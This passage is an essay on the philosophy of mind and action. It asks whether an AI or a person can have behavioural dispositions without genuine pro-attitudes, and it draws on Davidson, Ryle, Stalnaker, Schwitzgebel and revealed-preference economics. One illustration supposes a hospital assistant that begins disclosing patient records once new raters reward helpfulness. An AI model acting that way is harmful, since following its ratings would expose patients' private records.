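# Pro-Attitudes and Behavioural Dispositions: Whether the Contrast Is Coherent

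## What a pro-attitude is, and why the contrast with dispositions is in doubt

A pro-attitude is any mental state of favouring something, such as wanting, preferring, valuing, approving of or intending it. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as glass tends to shatter when struck. People often contrast the two, saying that an insect, a colleague or a computer program does not really want what it keeps bringing about, and only tends to behave as if it did. But many philosophers of mind hold that wanting something consists in having certain tendencies, and if they are right, it is hard to see what someone who says this is denying. Whether the contrast is coherent is a question for the philosophy of mind and of action, but it also comes up in disputes about language models, whose critics say that training gives them only shallow dispositions.

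Suppose a hospital installs three AI assistants to answer messages, and each refuses when a caller with no right to a patient's record asks for it. The refusals are identically worded but produced in different ways. The phrase-matcher compares each message with a stored list of phrases, such as "patient record" and "medical history", and sends a refusal when it finds a match. The rating-follower gives whatever reply human raters have approved in similar exchanges, and they have approved refusals. The privacy-guard acts to keep the record private, so its replies and any other actions it can take vary with what would keep the record from people who have no right to it.

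Suppose a nurse says that the phrase-matcher does not care about privacy and only has a tendency to refuse. Most hearers would agree. Yet the privacy-guard and any conscientious human clerk also have a tendency to refuse. By saying "only", the nurse implies that the phrase-matcher lacks something the clerk has, but does not say what. It could be a goal, a special kind of inner state, a feeling, a reason, or just more tendencies. If the nurse said the same about the privacy-guard, hearers would probably disagree with each other, and it is even less clear what they would be disagreeing about.

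### The term "pro-attitude"

Wolfsdorf's *Pro-Attitude* (2020) traces the term to British philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s, who coined it to help explain what "good" means. W. D. Ross's *The Nature of Goodness*, from the same period, shows why this was difficult. People call knives, liars, sunsets and conscientious acts good, and Ross doubted that these all share any one characteristic. He thought the word's uses are united by the speaker's "favourable attitude", which it always expresses. But he distinguished what a speaker expresses from what the speaker asserts. Someone who calls benevolence good expresses approval but makes a claim about benevolence. If the claim were about the speaker's own attitude, two people who called benevolence good and bad would each be describing their own minds, and would not contradict each other.

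Problems with emotivism, the theory that moral statements express feelings and assert nothing, also created a need for a broad word. Brand Blanshard, in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, recounts how moral philosophers came to doubt that "emotion" was the right name for what a moral judgement expresses, which might be an entreaty, an excuse, a wish or some form of command. "Attitude" could cover all of these. By Wolfsdorf's dating, the term "pro-attitude" was already in use by 1954, though writers sometimes credit it to P. H. Nowell-Smith's *Ethics*, published that year. Nowell-Smith himself was interested in the difference between practical and theoretical talk, and *Morals and Language* (1954) groups him on this point with Stephen Toulmin and R. M. Hare as followers of Hume.

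Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of action with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), a paper about what it is to act for a reason. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, an agent's reason consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson called the pair a primary reason and held that it causes the action. In his example, a man flips a switch and turns on a light, which alerts a burglar he doesn't know about. The man turns on the light intentionally, because he wants it on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on, but he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally, because he neither wants to nor knows that he is doing so.

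Davidson used "pro-attitude" for anything that could fill the first of those two places. The term covers wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, social conventions, and public and private goals and values, so far as these are attitudes of an agent towards actions of some kind. It applies both to a passing fancy that prompts one act and to a love of children that shows itself over a lifetime. The second example already looks a good deal like a standing tendency, so Davidson's usage gives no quick way to distinguish pro-attitudes from dispositions.

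Philosophers dispute whether all the states on this long list are of a single kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches, wishing never to have been born and having world conquest as a goal, and leaves open whether these are fundamentally one state or many. Wolfsdorf thinks the term "pro-attitude" is ambiguous. In one sense it refers to states modelled on wanting, which he calls conative (a state of striving), and in the other to states modelled on liking, which he calls evaluative. Some supposed pro-attitudes, such as hope, fit neither sense. If he is right, someone who says that the rating-follower has no pro-attitude towards privacy could mean either that it doesn't strive for privacy or that it doesn't regard privacy with favour, and evidence against one of these claims need not be evidence against the other.

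### Dispositions, profiles and causal roles

Philosophers describe a disposition by its stimulus and its manifestation. For fragility, these are something like a blow and breaking. A disposition may never manifest. A glass that spends its whole existence safe in a cupboard is still fragile. Oddly, then, objects can differ in their dispositions through merely possible behaviour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006).

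On the simplest analysis, a thing has a disposition to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* were it to undergo *s*. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, states this analysis and calls it false. One problem is that something else can prevent the response. A glass inside good packing material would survive a blow, but most people would still call it fragile. In other cases, a thing would give the response without having the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam is within earshot and would come and tear the dish apart, so it would break after a blow even though it is not fragile. Lewis's reply was that fragile things break by a direct and standard process, which does not depend on a bystander's reaction. Other philosophers keep the conditional analysis and include the bystander's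 absence in the description of the stimulus.

The case of the angry bystander has a parallel for refusals. Imagine another hospital program that would hand over any record on request, but a filter elsewhere on the network replaces its answers with refusals, so callers see no difference. The program and the filter together tend to refuse, but the program alone does not. The puzzle about pro-attitudes concerns only systems that have a tendency and nothing more, not systems that merely seem to have one.

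A behavioural disposition is a disposition whose manifestation is outward behaviour, including speech and text output. The same encyclopedia entry points out that ordinary words such as "fragile" leave the stimulus and the manifestation vague. For example, it is unclear whether twisting is a stimulus or whether splintering counts as breaking. "Tends to refuse" names a behavioural disposition but leaves open what triggers the refusal. Specifying the trigger shows that the three assistants have different dispositions. The phrase-matcher is disposed to refuse when a message contains a listed phrase, the rating-follower when raters have approved refusals in similar exchanges, and the privacy-guard when an answer would expose the record. These conditions have coincided in every message so far, but they might not in the next one.

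An attitude usually involves several dispositions. In an example from *Desire*, Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and feel the urge to if she does not. She will also find the thought of tea pleasant and the absence of tea unpleasant, keep thinking about tea, and regard it as a good idea. An attitude's dispositional profile is the whole set of dispositions characteristic of having it. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the account of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who calls such a set a stereotype. He holds that a person has the attitude when their dispositions match the stereotype appropriately, and that how close the match must be depends on context and the judgement of whoever is ascribing the attitude.

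Several of Nora's tendencies are tendencies to feel or think something, which nobody could see from outside. Such tendencies help distinguish belief from pretence. A president's sycophant may have all the outward dispositions of someone who thinks the president good and wise, while believing the contrary. What she lacks is hard to explain in terms of behaviour alone, but easier if we also consider what she tends to think and feel when she is alone.

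Functionalism, a close relative of these views, holds that a state is the mental state it is because of its causal role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. For a functionalist, the desire for water is roughly whatever state a lack of water tends to produce and which, together with a belief that there is water in the kitchen, tends to make a person go there. Neurons can fill this role, and in principle so can silicon. Functionalists usually say that some inner state occupies the role. Many dispositionalists hold only that to ascribe an attitude is to describe how someone tends to behave, without any commitment about what inside the person produces that behaviour. This disagreement will matter later, but both parties explain attitudes by what they would lead to in various circumstances.

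### The puzzle and the possible verdicts

Views of this sort are close to orthodoxy. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives belief as an example of a mental state with dispositional implications, since whoever believes something is disposed to act suitably when the occasion arises. According to the *Desire* entry, the most widely held theory of desire is the action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. But if an attitude is a set of dispositions, then saying that an assistant has "only dispositions" seems to exclude nothing, and someone who grants it the dispositions but not the attitude appears to grant and deny the same thing.

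Everyday cases do not easily resolve the puzzle. A woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter but presumably no desire to, so the contrast seems to hold in her case. On the standard revision of the action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* likely to bring it about. The woman does not seek out situations that she believes will make her stutter, so on this account she has no desire to stutter. But what she lacks is still a disposition, so the contrast is now between a simple tendency and a more elaborate one. This is probably a weaker contrast than the nurse had in mind.

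Someone might conclude that the contrast makes no sense. "He is not a bachelor, only a man who has never married" has the form of a contrast but no content, and "it does not want this, it only has all the dispositions of wanting it" may be empty in the same way. If so, the nurse's remark about the phrase-matcher is either confused or a clumsy way of saying that it has too few dispositions.

A more cautious verdict is that the contrast makes sense but never marks a real difference. Philosophers' stock example of this is the phrase "an animal with a heart but no kidneys". Anyone can understand the phrase, but the example assumes that no animal fits it. Similarly, one could admit that a being with every disposition of wanting but no want is conceivable, and still hold that anything that actually has those dispositions also has the want.

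The remaining verdict is that the contrast marks a real difference, as "not gold, only something yellow and shiny" does. Anyone who holds this view has to say what the difference is. Fool's gold differs from gold in being iron sulphide. For the phrase-matcher, the candidates include the inner cause of its refusals and the absence of a goal, of any representation of a goal, or of feeling or evaluation. These candidates may classify the three assistants differently. Whether the contrast makes sense also depends on which dispositions the speaker means. A philosopher who builds attitudes out of dispositions to feel and think as well as to act can truly say that the sycophant has only behavioural dispositions, but may find no sense in saying that a person with all of these dispositions has only dispositions.

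### What hangs on the answer

The most practical question is whether the contrast helps us predict behaviour. Suppose a caller asks, "What did the doctor tell Mrs Okafor on Tuesday?" The phrase-matcher answers, because the message contains none of the listed phrases. If the hospital hires new raters who prize helpfulness above discretion, the rating-follower begins to disclose as it learns from their ratings. If a doctor leaves a record open on a screen in the waiting room, there is no request to refuse, and only the privacy-guard closes the file. If "it does not really value privacy" is shorthand for predictions like these, people can test it. But if a critic would still say it of an assistant that passed every such test, the remark must mean something other than these predictions.

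Another difficulty concerns explanation. Davidson observed that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. A records clerk may value patients' privacy and yet turn a caller away because he dislikes the man's voice. Citing privacy would make the refusal look sensible, but it would be the wrong explanation. For Davidson, an attitude explains an act only if it causes the act. So when we say that an assistant refused because it valued privacy, we claim more than that its refusal fits that value. And if valuing privacy were only a tendency to refuse, the explanation might amount only to "it refused because it tends to refuse".

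Suppose an assistant refuses a request and says, "Showing you this record would be wrong." An emotivist would count this as a genuine moral utterance only if the assistant has an attitude for it to express. Ross was not an emotivist, since he thought that in judging a thing good we say something about the thing. But he also held that no one judges a thing good without reacting favourably to it, and that no one can approve of a thing without thinking it worthy of approval. His view extends easily to judgements of wrongness. It implies that an assistant that makes a moral judgement must have an attitude for or against the act and think that the act deserves it. The phrase-matcher could send the same sentence, and the sentence might well be true, but if the nurse is right about the phrase-matcher, it has made no judgement.

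## Theories on which an attitude is a pattern of dispositions

### Ryle

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the usual starting point for theories that identify attitudes with dispositions. Ryle thought that to call a man vain is to say what to expect from him. The man will talk a lot about himself, seek out eminent people, reject criticism and steer away from conversations about other people's merits. He will also daydream about his own successes and avoid recalling his failures. Ryle was arguing against the view that the mind is a hidden place where private events occur and then cause the body to move. On that view, calling the man vain would be a guess about those events.

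Ryle treated belief as a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin will readily say so, accept what follows from it and object when others deny it. He will also skate warily, warn other skaters, shudder, and imagine accidents. None of these responses is the belief, and nobody could complete the list. The brittleness of a glass, by contrast, shows itself more or less only in breaking.

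Schwitzgebel (2012) emphasises in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* that the word "disposition" also covers several things that Ryle kept apart. A husband may have the capacity to smooth over quarrels without tending to do so. Someone may tend to make arithmetic mistakes while listening to music, but it would be odd to call that a capacity. A vase can be liable to break without being prone to break. Different attitudes may need different kinds of disposition. Schwitzgebel suggests that love might require tendencies that actually manifest, while knowledge might be closer to a capacity. So saying that an assistant "has a disposition to protect privacy" could mean that it would reliably do so, or only that it could.

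Ryle's view of explanation conflicts with Davidson's. Ryle thought that when we say a man boasted because he was vain, we are saying that he tends to boast in that sort of company, much as we might say that a glass broke because it was brittle. We are not naming an earlier event that caused the boast. Later dispositionalists need not follow him on this. Owens (2014) agrees that ascribing a mental state does not pick out an inner state with a particular causal role, but argues that the ascription can still explain causally.

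### Why belief and desire need each other

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, in separate books of 1957, explained why the simplest theory based on Ryle's idea fails. That theory assigns each attitude its own behaviour, so that believing it will rain is being disposed to carry an umbrella. But what people do when they believe it will rain depends on what they want, and someone who enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Equally, a desire to stay dry leads people to carry umbrellas only if they believe that it will rain and that umbrellas keep rain off. A behaviourist therefore has to mention desires when defining belief and beliefs when defining desire, so neither definition gets rid of mental terms.

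Robert Stalnaker accepted this interdependence and built it into his definitions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, a paper on whether artificial systems have mental lives and interests, quote his formulation from 1984, which comes to this:

- An agent desires that P if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if its beliefs were true.
- An agent believes that P if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true.

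The condition about true beliefs allows for mistakes. A clerk who wants to protect Mrs Okafor's record may lock away the wrong folder. This doesn't protect her record, but it would have if he had been right about which folder was hers, so the action still fits the desire.

Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1990 definition of belief has a similar structure. On her account, someone believes that a state of affairs obtains just in case they are disposed to act as if it did, given their desires, their needs and the external circumstances. Because the object of belief is a state of affairs rather than a sentence, her definition also covers infants and animals that have no language.

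Defining belief through desire and desire through belief would be circular if we had to apply the definitions one at a time, but we can apply them together, as we solve two equations in two unknowns. We look for a set of beliefs and a set of desires that jointly fit everything the agent is disposed to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accordingly say that a dispositionalist has to check whether an agent's behavioural dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

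Too many combinations of belief and desire may fit the same dispositions. Suppose a clerk locks the filing cabinet every night. She may want the records hidden and believe that locking the cabinet hides them, or she may want them exposed and believe that locking it exposes them. If her odd beliefs and desires offset each other throughout, the second reading fits her conduct as well as the first. Stalnaker therefore also required a belief to be a state that, when all is working well, the agent is in because the world is as she believes it to be. The clerk has watched people try the locked cabinet and give up. That experience should have removed any belief that locking it exposes the records, so Stalnaker's condition counts against the second reading.

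On any of these accounts, no single tendency to produce an output is a desire. One clerk refuses a caller because he cares about privacy and takes the caller for a stranger. Another refuses because he dislikes the caller and thinks a refusal will hurt. The first clerk would hand over the file if he believed the caller was the patient. On Stalnaker's definition, wanting a record kept private is being disposed to do whatever would keep it private if one's beliefs were true, which only sometimes includes refusing a caller. The phrase-matcher is far from having this disposition, since it would refuse even the patient herself.

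Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call theories like Stalnaker's and Marcus's narrow dispositionalism because they do not mention conscious experience. These theories allow for dispositions to form other mental states, but Stalnaker identifies those states, too, by their role in explaining behaviour. Narrow dispositionalism requires very little of an agent's internal workings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that even a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns to act in ways that gain reward, could have beliefs on these theories if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goal.

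Critics of narrow dispositionalism say it counts some things as desires that are not desires. The theory's reference to belief may rule out tics and stutters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harder case from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and because he is nervous, this belief disposes him to serve that way, though he does not want to double fault. Other critics say the theory excludes real desires. A person can apparently want never to have been born, or want pi to be a rational number, though no action would help bring about either. A defender can call these states wishes rather than desires, or can insist that people have some disposition to act even in these cases, though sensible people seldom act on it. The first reply seems better, but it admits that some states of favouring are not desires in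 the theory's sense, so the theory would not cover all pro-attitudes.

### Smith on direction of fit

If beliefs and desires are both dispositions that lead to action, a dispositionalist needs a way to tell them apart. Many philosophers say that they differ in "direction of fit", an idea they trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. She imagined a man going round the shops with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he should change the basket's contents, whereas the detective should correct his list if it doesn't match the basket. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's. Philosophers have not agreed on what this comparison literally amounts to.

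In "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), Michael Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by their dispositions. When a person perceives that not-P, a belief that P tends to go out of existence, whereas a desire that P tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that P. Suppose a clerk believes that a cabinet is locked and also wants it to be locked. When he pulls the handle and the door swings open, he stops believing that it is locked but still wants it to be, so he goes to look for the key. If Smith is right, even the basic difference between believing and wanting is a difference between two sets of dispositions, and nothing further is needed to make a state a desire.

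The main objection, which David Sobel and David Copp made in 2001, concerns what Smith means by a perception that not-P. If perceiving that not-P means coming to believe it, Smith has used belief to explain belief. If it only means that things look that way, some beliefs don't disappear when his account says they should. People who know that the two lines in a familiar illusion are equal still believe this when the lines look unequal. Desires, on Smith's account, are supposed to persist when the person perceives that not-P, but some don't. A fair-weather fan may stop wanting his team to win as soon as he sees that it is losing.

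Smith spoke only of what these states *tend* to do, so a few exceptions do not refute him. But he then needs to explain why the fan's desire is the exception and the clerk's is the rule. One answer, which some philosophers give as their reading of direction of fit, is that a belief *ought* to give way to contrary evidence and a desire need not. That may well be right, but it does not explain the difference by dispositions alone.

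### Schwitzgebel's wide dispositionalism

Eric Schwitzgebel has defended his stereotype account for over two decades, and it covers more of a person's life than Stalnaker's or Marcus's. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) illustrates it with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief has behavioural dispositions, such as to look in the fridge when they want a beer or to offer one to a thirsty guest. They also have phenomenal dispositions, to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there. Finally, they have cognitive dispositions, to enter further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even inward assent to the words "there's beer in my fridge" is not enough, since people sometimes assent to what they do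 not understand and sometimes deceive themselves.

This kind of theory is called wide dispositionalism because it includes conscious experience, but Ryle's theory may already have included it. In a blog post on desire, Schwitzgebel presented the inclusion of experience as an innovation of this century. A reader, Michael Kremer, responded by pointing to the vain man's daydreams in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*. Schwitzgebel was sympathetic to this reading but replied that Ryle had tended to play down experience and had done too little to stop people from taking him for a behaviourist.

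These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. Joe may believe that he has beer and yet tell a guest that he has none, because he is stingy or because a gunman has ordered him to. Schwitzgebel considers a rough test for whether such a lapse counts against the belief. If Joe is just being stingy, he departs from the stereotype only with guests, and he will still go to the fridge when he is thirsty. If he has no motive to lie and understands the question, but still denies having beer, we expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways too, and we conclude that he doesn't know the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could turn this into an exact rule, but he thinks that scientific generalisations have similar exceptions and that scientists still use them productively.

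Joe's excuse mentions his desire to keep his beer, so the interdependence that Chisholm and Geach pointed out is still there. It also affects the cognitive dispositions, because the states they lead to are themselves attitudes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who reject dispositionalism, observe that on Schwitzgebel's view those further states will again be dispositions to act and feel. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, accepts this and borrows a technique from David Lewis, who had adapted it from Frank Ramsey. Write out everything that ordinary psychology holds about attitudes as one long statement, and replace every attitude word with a variable. The result has the form

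*There are states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)*

where T mentions only circumstances, behaviour, conscious experiences and relations among the x's. To have a given belief is then to be in the state with that belief's place in the network. The attitude words have all gone at once, although nobody could have removed them one by one. Stalnaker's two definitions work on the same principle, with belief and desire in the network and conscious experience left out. For Schwitzgebel, the x's are only placeholders in a pattern and need not correspond to separate parts of a brain or machine.

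Schwitzgebel often compares attitudes with personality traits. Extraverts tend to enjoy parties, talk a lot, make friends easily and take the lead in company, and being an extravert is plausibly just matching this pattern well enough. Presumably something in an extravert's brain sustains the pattern, but nobody thinks that someone with the whole pattern might still not be an extravert. Some states, such as wanting constant attention, could be classed as either attitudes or traits. Schwitzgebel also describes a man who believes that he is God's gift to women. The man carries himself with sexual arrogance, expects women to welcome his advances, and quickly forgets or explains away their refusals. He may be an atheist who would never say the sentence to himself. It still seems fair to ascribe some such belief to him, and in doing so we seem to be describing how he lives.

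People match traits to different degrees, and Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of attitudes. Alfred owes his career partly to Bertie, an older manager who has since been forced into early retirement. Alfred sincerely tells his wife that he is grateful, and he can sometimes make himself feel it. At other times he resents the connection and thinks he would have risen without Bertie's help. He would react with gratitude if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful. On his view, once we have described how Alfred is disposed to react in all these situations, there is nothing left to find out about whether he is really grateful.

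This answer suits Alfred, whose reactions depend on the occasion. It less obviously suits someone torn between two options at the same moment. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues that philosophers had failed to recognise that a person might have conflicting behavioural dispositions, and that this is a problem for the metaphysics of desire. If wanting to stay is a disposition to stay and wanting to leave is a disposition to leave, a person who wants both is disposed to do two things that she cannot do together. A dispositionalist can say that each disposition would show itself if the other were absent, but it then takes some care to say what each consists in while the other is present.

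### Desiring, valuing and believing good

Schwitzgebel writes mostly about belief, and his fullest treatment of desire is a short sketch, *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024). It begins with his desire that his daughter do well in school. He is disposed to encourage her and to leave her alone while she does her homework. He would feel good if he heard of her successes and anxious if she seemed to be neglecting her work. He is also disposed to make certain plans, and to reject desires that conflict with this one, such as a desire that she drop out for a career in fashion. Nearly every theorist would agree that someone with the desire usually has dispositions like these. Schwitzgebel's distinctive claim is that the desire consists in nothing else, and that a stored representation or a state of the brain's reward system matters only so far as it sustains the pattern of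 dispositions.

Schwitzgebel applies the dispositional account to brief desires as well as lasting ones. A man who wants a beer during a match is disposed to fetch one at the next break and to be disappointed if he has run out. These dispositions vanish once he has the beer. He may also feel a craving, but Schwitzgebel treats the feeling as a sign of the desire or a surface manifestation of it. If the feeling occurs without the other dispositions, he calls it a "wraith" of a desire. A dieter looking at a chocolate cake is another in-between case. He feels the urge to eat it, plans ways to avoid it, and sincerely says that he wants to leave it alone. Schwitzgebel prefers to describe this mixture of dispositions rather than credit the dieter with two complete and conflicting desires.

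Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good*, thinks that valuing and desiring are the same kind of state. "Valuing" sounds more lasting and more intellectual, so it would be odd to speak of valuing a slice of cake, but he compares the difference to that between "bravery" and "courage". His main example is a nineteen-year-old neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and regretted that he could not afford a four-year university. If Ethan generally lived as this suggests, he wanted the truck more than the university place, valued it more, and believed it more important to have. Schwitzgebel says that approximately the same dispositions make all three descriptions true.

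A reader of that post replied with a case in which believing good and desiring seem to differ. He believes that it would be better for two eight-year-old strangers to be saved from drowning than for his own eight-year-old daughter to be saved, yet he would prefer that his daughter be saved. This combination is psychologically ordinary. Schwitzgebel answered that "better" has several senses, and that the objection has less force if we do not read it as "better from an impartial point of view". That is fair up to a point, but the father does have the impartial belief, and it comes with many dispositions of its own, such as being ready to agree that a stranger who saved the other two children did the right thing. The case suggests that believing good and desiring overlap most when the person's own interests and attachments do not compete with anyone else's.

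Another reader objected that the overlap follows only if one already accepts Schwitzgebel's theory. If beliefs and desires are discrete inner states that contribute to behaviour in distinctive ways, they are plainly different, however similar Ethan's dispositions make them look. Schwitzgebel agreed, and counted the overlap as a point in his theory's favour. His view also bears on the ambiguity Wolfsdorf found in "pro-attitude", between striving for something and regarding it with favour. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe a similar split among theories of desire, some of which treat desires as motivational states and others as positive evaluations. If Schwitzgebel is right, the two kinds of theory emphasise different parts of one broad pattern of dispositions, and the dispute between them is partly about which part to call desire.

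Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief, and he holds that an entity with no such experiences could be at best a borderline believer. His approach implies the same for desire, and some wide theories of desire are stricter. On the hedonic theory, for instance, to desire that P is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that P, so a being incapable of pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that including experience explains more than cognitive dispositions already do. In his later paper, he gives a practical reason for including it, which is that we ascribe beliefs partly because we care what other people inwardly think and feel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine an advanced alien species making contact with humanity, and say that we could plausibly know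 its members had beliefs and desires while we were still unsure whether they were conscious. This is a good point against requiring consciousness for beliefs and desires, but it is less clear that we would still attribute them to the aliens after learning that they felt nothing.

### Interpretationism

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett approached attitudes from the position of someone trying to make sense of an agent. Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a speaker with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's beliefs. Suppose the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever a cabinet door is open. To work out what the sentence means, the interpreter has to assume something about what the speaker believes, and vice versa. The interpreter therefore has to work out both together, and can do so only by supposing that the speaker is broadly rational and right about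 most obvious things. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs.

On Dennett's version, a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This seems to count too many things as believers, since we could predict a thermometer by saying that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report the truth. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett answers that a system has beliefs and desires only if ascribing them explains it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The phrase-matcher fails this condition, since anyone who has its list of phrases can predict perfectly when it will refuse and when it will disclose a record by mistake. But it would be hard to see what the privacy-guard's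 closing a file and refusing a caller have in common without mentioning a goal.

Interpretationism is close to narrow dispositionalism. Both depend on how an agent would act and speak in many possible circumstances, and neither requires any particular inner structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think they differ mainly in emphasis. Schwitzgebel asks whether an agent's dispositions match what ordinary people would regard as characteristic of the attitude, while an interpretationist asks which beliefs and desires would make the agent's conduct most rational, and so may be quicker to look for a tidy reading of someone like Alfred. Schwitzgebel calls interpretationism a close cousin of his view, but says a crucial difference is that standard versions give less prominence to dispositions to have experiences.

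Interpretationism also differs from functionalism in taking a desire to be a state of the whole organism, not of some part inside it. This may seem hard to square with Davidson's claim that reasons cause actions. He reconciled the two by holding that every particular mental event is also a physical event, and so can cause things in the ordinary way, although no strict laws connect mental and physical types of event.

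William Child distinguishes the claim that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it from the weaker claim that the two always go together. Applied to wanting, the weaker claim implies that an agent we could interpret perfectly as wanting something does want it, but its wanting could still consist in something other than being interpretable that way.

### Preferences in economics

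Economists have a parallel dispute about whether preferences are patterns of choice or states of mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that did without psychological notions of satisfaction, and it grew into the theory of revealed preference. A person who chooses A when B is also available reveals a preference for A over B. The theory also sets conditions of consistency. For example, someone who picks A when B is available should not pick B on another occasion when A is available. On the strictest reading, the preference is the pattern of choices.

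Choices can seem too crude to show how *much* a person prefers one thing to another. But if someone's preferences are consistent enough, and include preferences among gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive strengths from them. Suppose a records clerk can work mornings (A), afternoons (B) or nights (C), and she ranks A over B over C. The hospital also offers her a lottery with a 70% chance of mornings and a 30% chance of nights. She turns out to be indifferent between this lottery and a certain place on the afternoon shift. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and since she is indifferent, B has the same utility as the lottery:

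u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

We can now predict other choices. If the hospital raises the chance of mornings to 80%, the lottery is worth 0.8, so she should take it. If the chance falls to 60%, she should take the afternoons.

The value 0.7 describes which lotteries she would accept in exchange for B, not an amount of anything in her head. We could equally have set u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 50, which would make u(B) = 85. All the predictions would be the same, because B would still lie 70% of the way from C to A. We can't infer from the number why she would accept those lotteries. She might picture each shift and go by how pleasant it seems, or she might feel nothing either way and follow a rule that her mother taught her. A scheduling program with a table of acceptable swaps could make the same choices, and we would then assign it the same utilities. Nor can we use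 the number to separate her liking for afternoons from a dislike of gambling, since a clerk who was only mildly fond of afternoons but hated uncertainty might give the same answers.

The derivation also assumes that she believes the odds. Suppose she suspects that the lottery favours senior staff and puts her chance of mornings at 50%. Then the same indifference gives u(B) = 0.5. So a single choice fits many combinations of belief and utility, just as a single refusal fits many combinations of belief and desire. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a rich enough set of consistent preferences can fix a person's probabilities and utilities together, given certain assumptions, including that the value of an outcome does not depend on how the rest of the world turns out.

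Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), makes this dependence on belief a central objection to revealed preference. He points out elsewhere that Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead. Romeo could in fact have lived with her, but his choice does not reveal that he would rather die than do so. Hausman takes preferences to be comparative evaluations based on everything the person considers relevant, and he holds that they lead to choice only in combination with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty for any view that measures the strength of a desire by its power over action. A parent may be readier to act for a child's good when cheerful and wide awake than when gloomy or half asleep. We would not normally say that the parent's desire for the child's welfare had changed in strength, only that it was better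 or worse placed to influence action.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016) also defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists know through their effects but do not identify with those effects. Even if choices are an economist's only evidence about preferences, it does not follow that preferences are just choices. Dietrich and List do not think that economists should study brains instead, because they consider mental states distinct from the brain processes that underlie them.

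In "Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental", Francesco Guala (2019) argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on belief and can have many different causal bases. He rejects both the behavioural and the mental view of preferences. His account would explain why economists can use the same theory of choice for people, animals and firms without taking a position on what a preference is. A firm may choose consistently because its directors follow a voting procedure, and a rat because of how its reward system works. On Guala's view, an economist who ascribes a preference to either assumes that something underlies its choices but does not have to identify it.

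Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down*, apply the question to valuing. They contrast the view that what people value is a matter of their surface dispositions with the view that it lies deeper. They think the choice between these views matters to behavioural welfare economics, where economists try to work out what would benefit people whose choices are inconsistent. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes every morning and throws them away every night. An economist who takes valuing to lie at the surface can only report both habits, while one who takes it to lie deeper can ask which habit goes against what the smoker values.

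## The argument that the contrast is empty, premise by premise

If attitudes are patterns of dispositions, the nurse seems to contradict herself when she says that an assistant does not want privacy and only has behavioural dispositions. Written out in steps, the argument against her is this:

1. To have a pro-attitude is to have a certain dispositional profile.
2. Everything in the profile is either a behavioural disposition or definable through behavioural dispositions.
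3. So having the attitude is nothing over and above having behavioural dispositions.
4. So anyone who says "it has only the behavioural dispositions, not the attitude" denies what they have just asserted.

### Is an attitude nothing but its profile?

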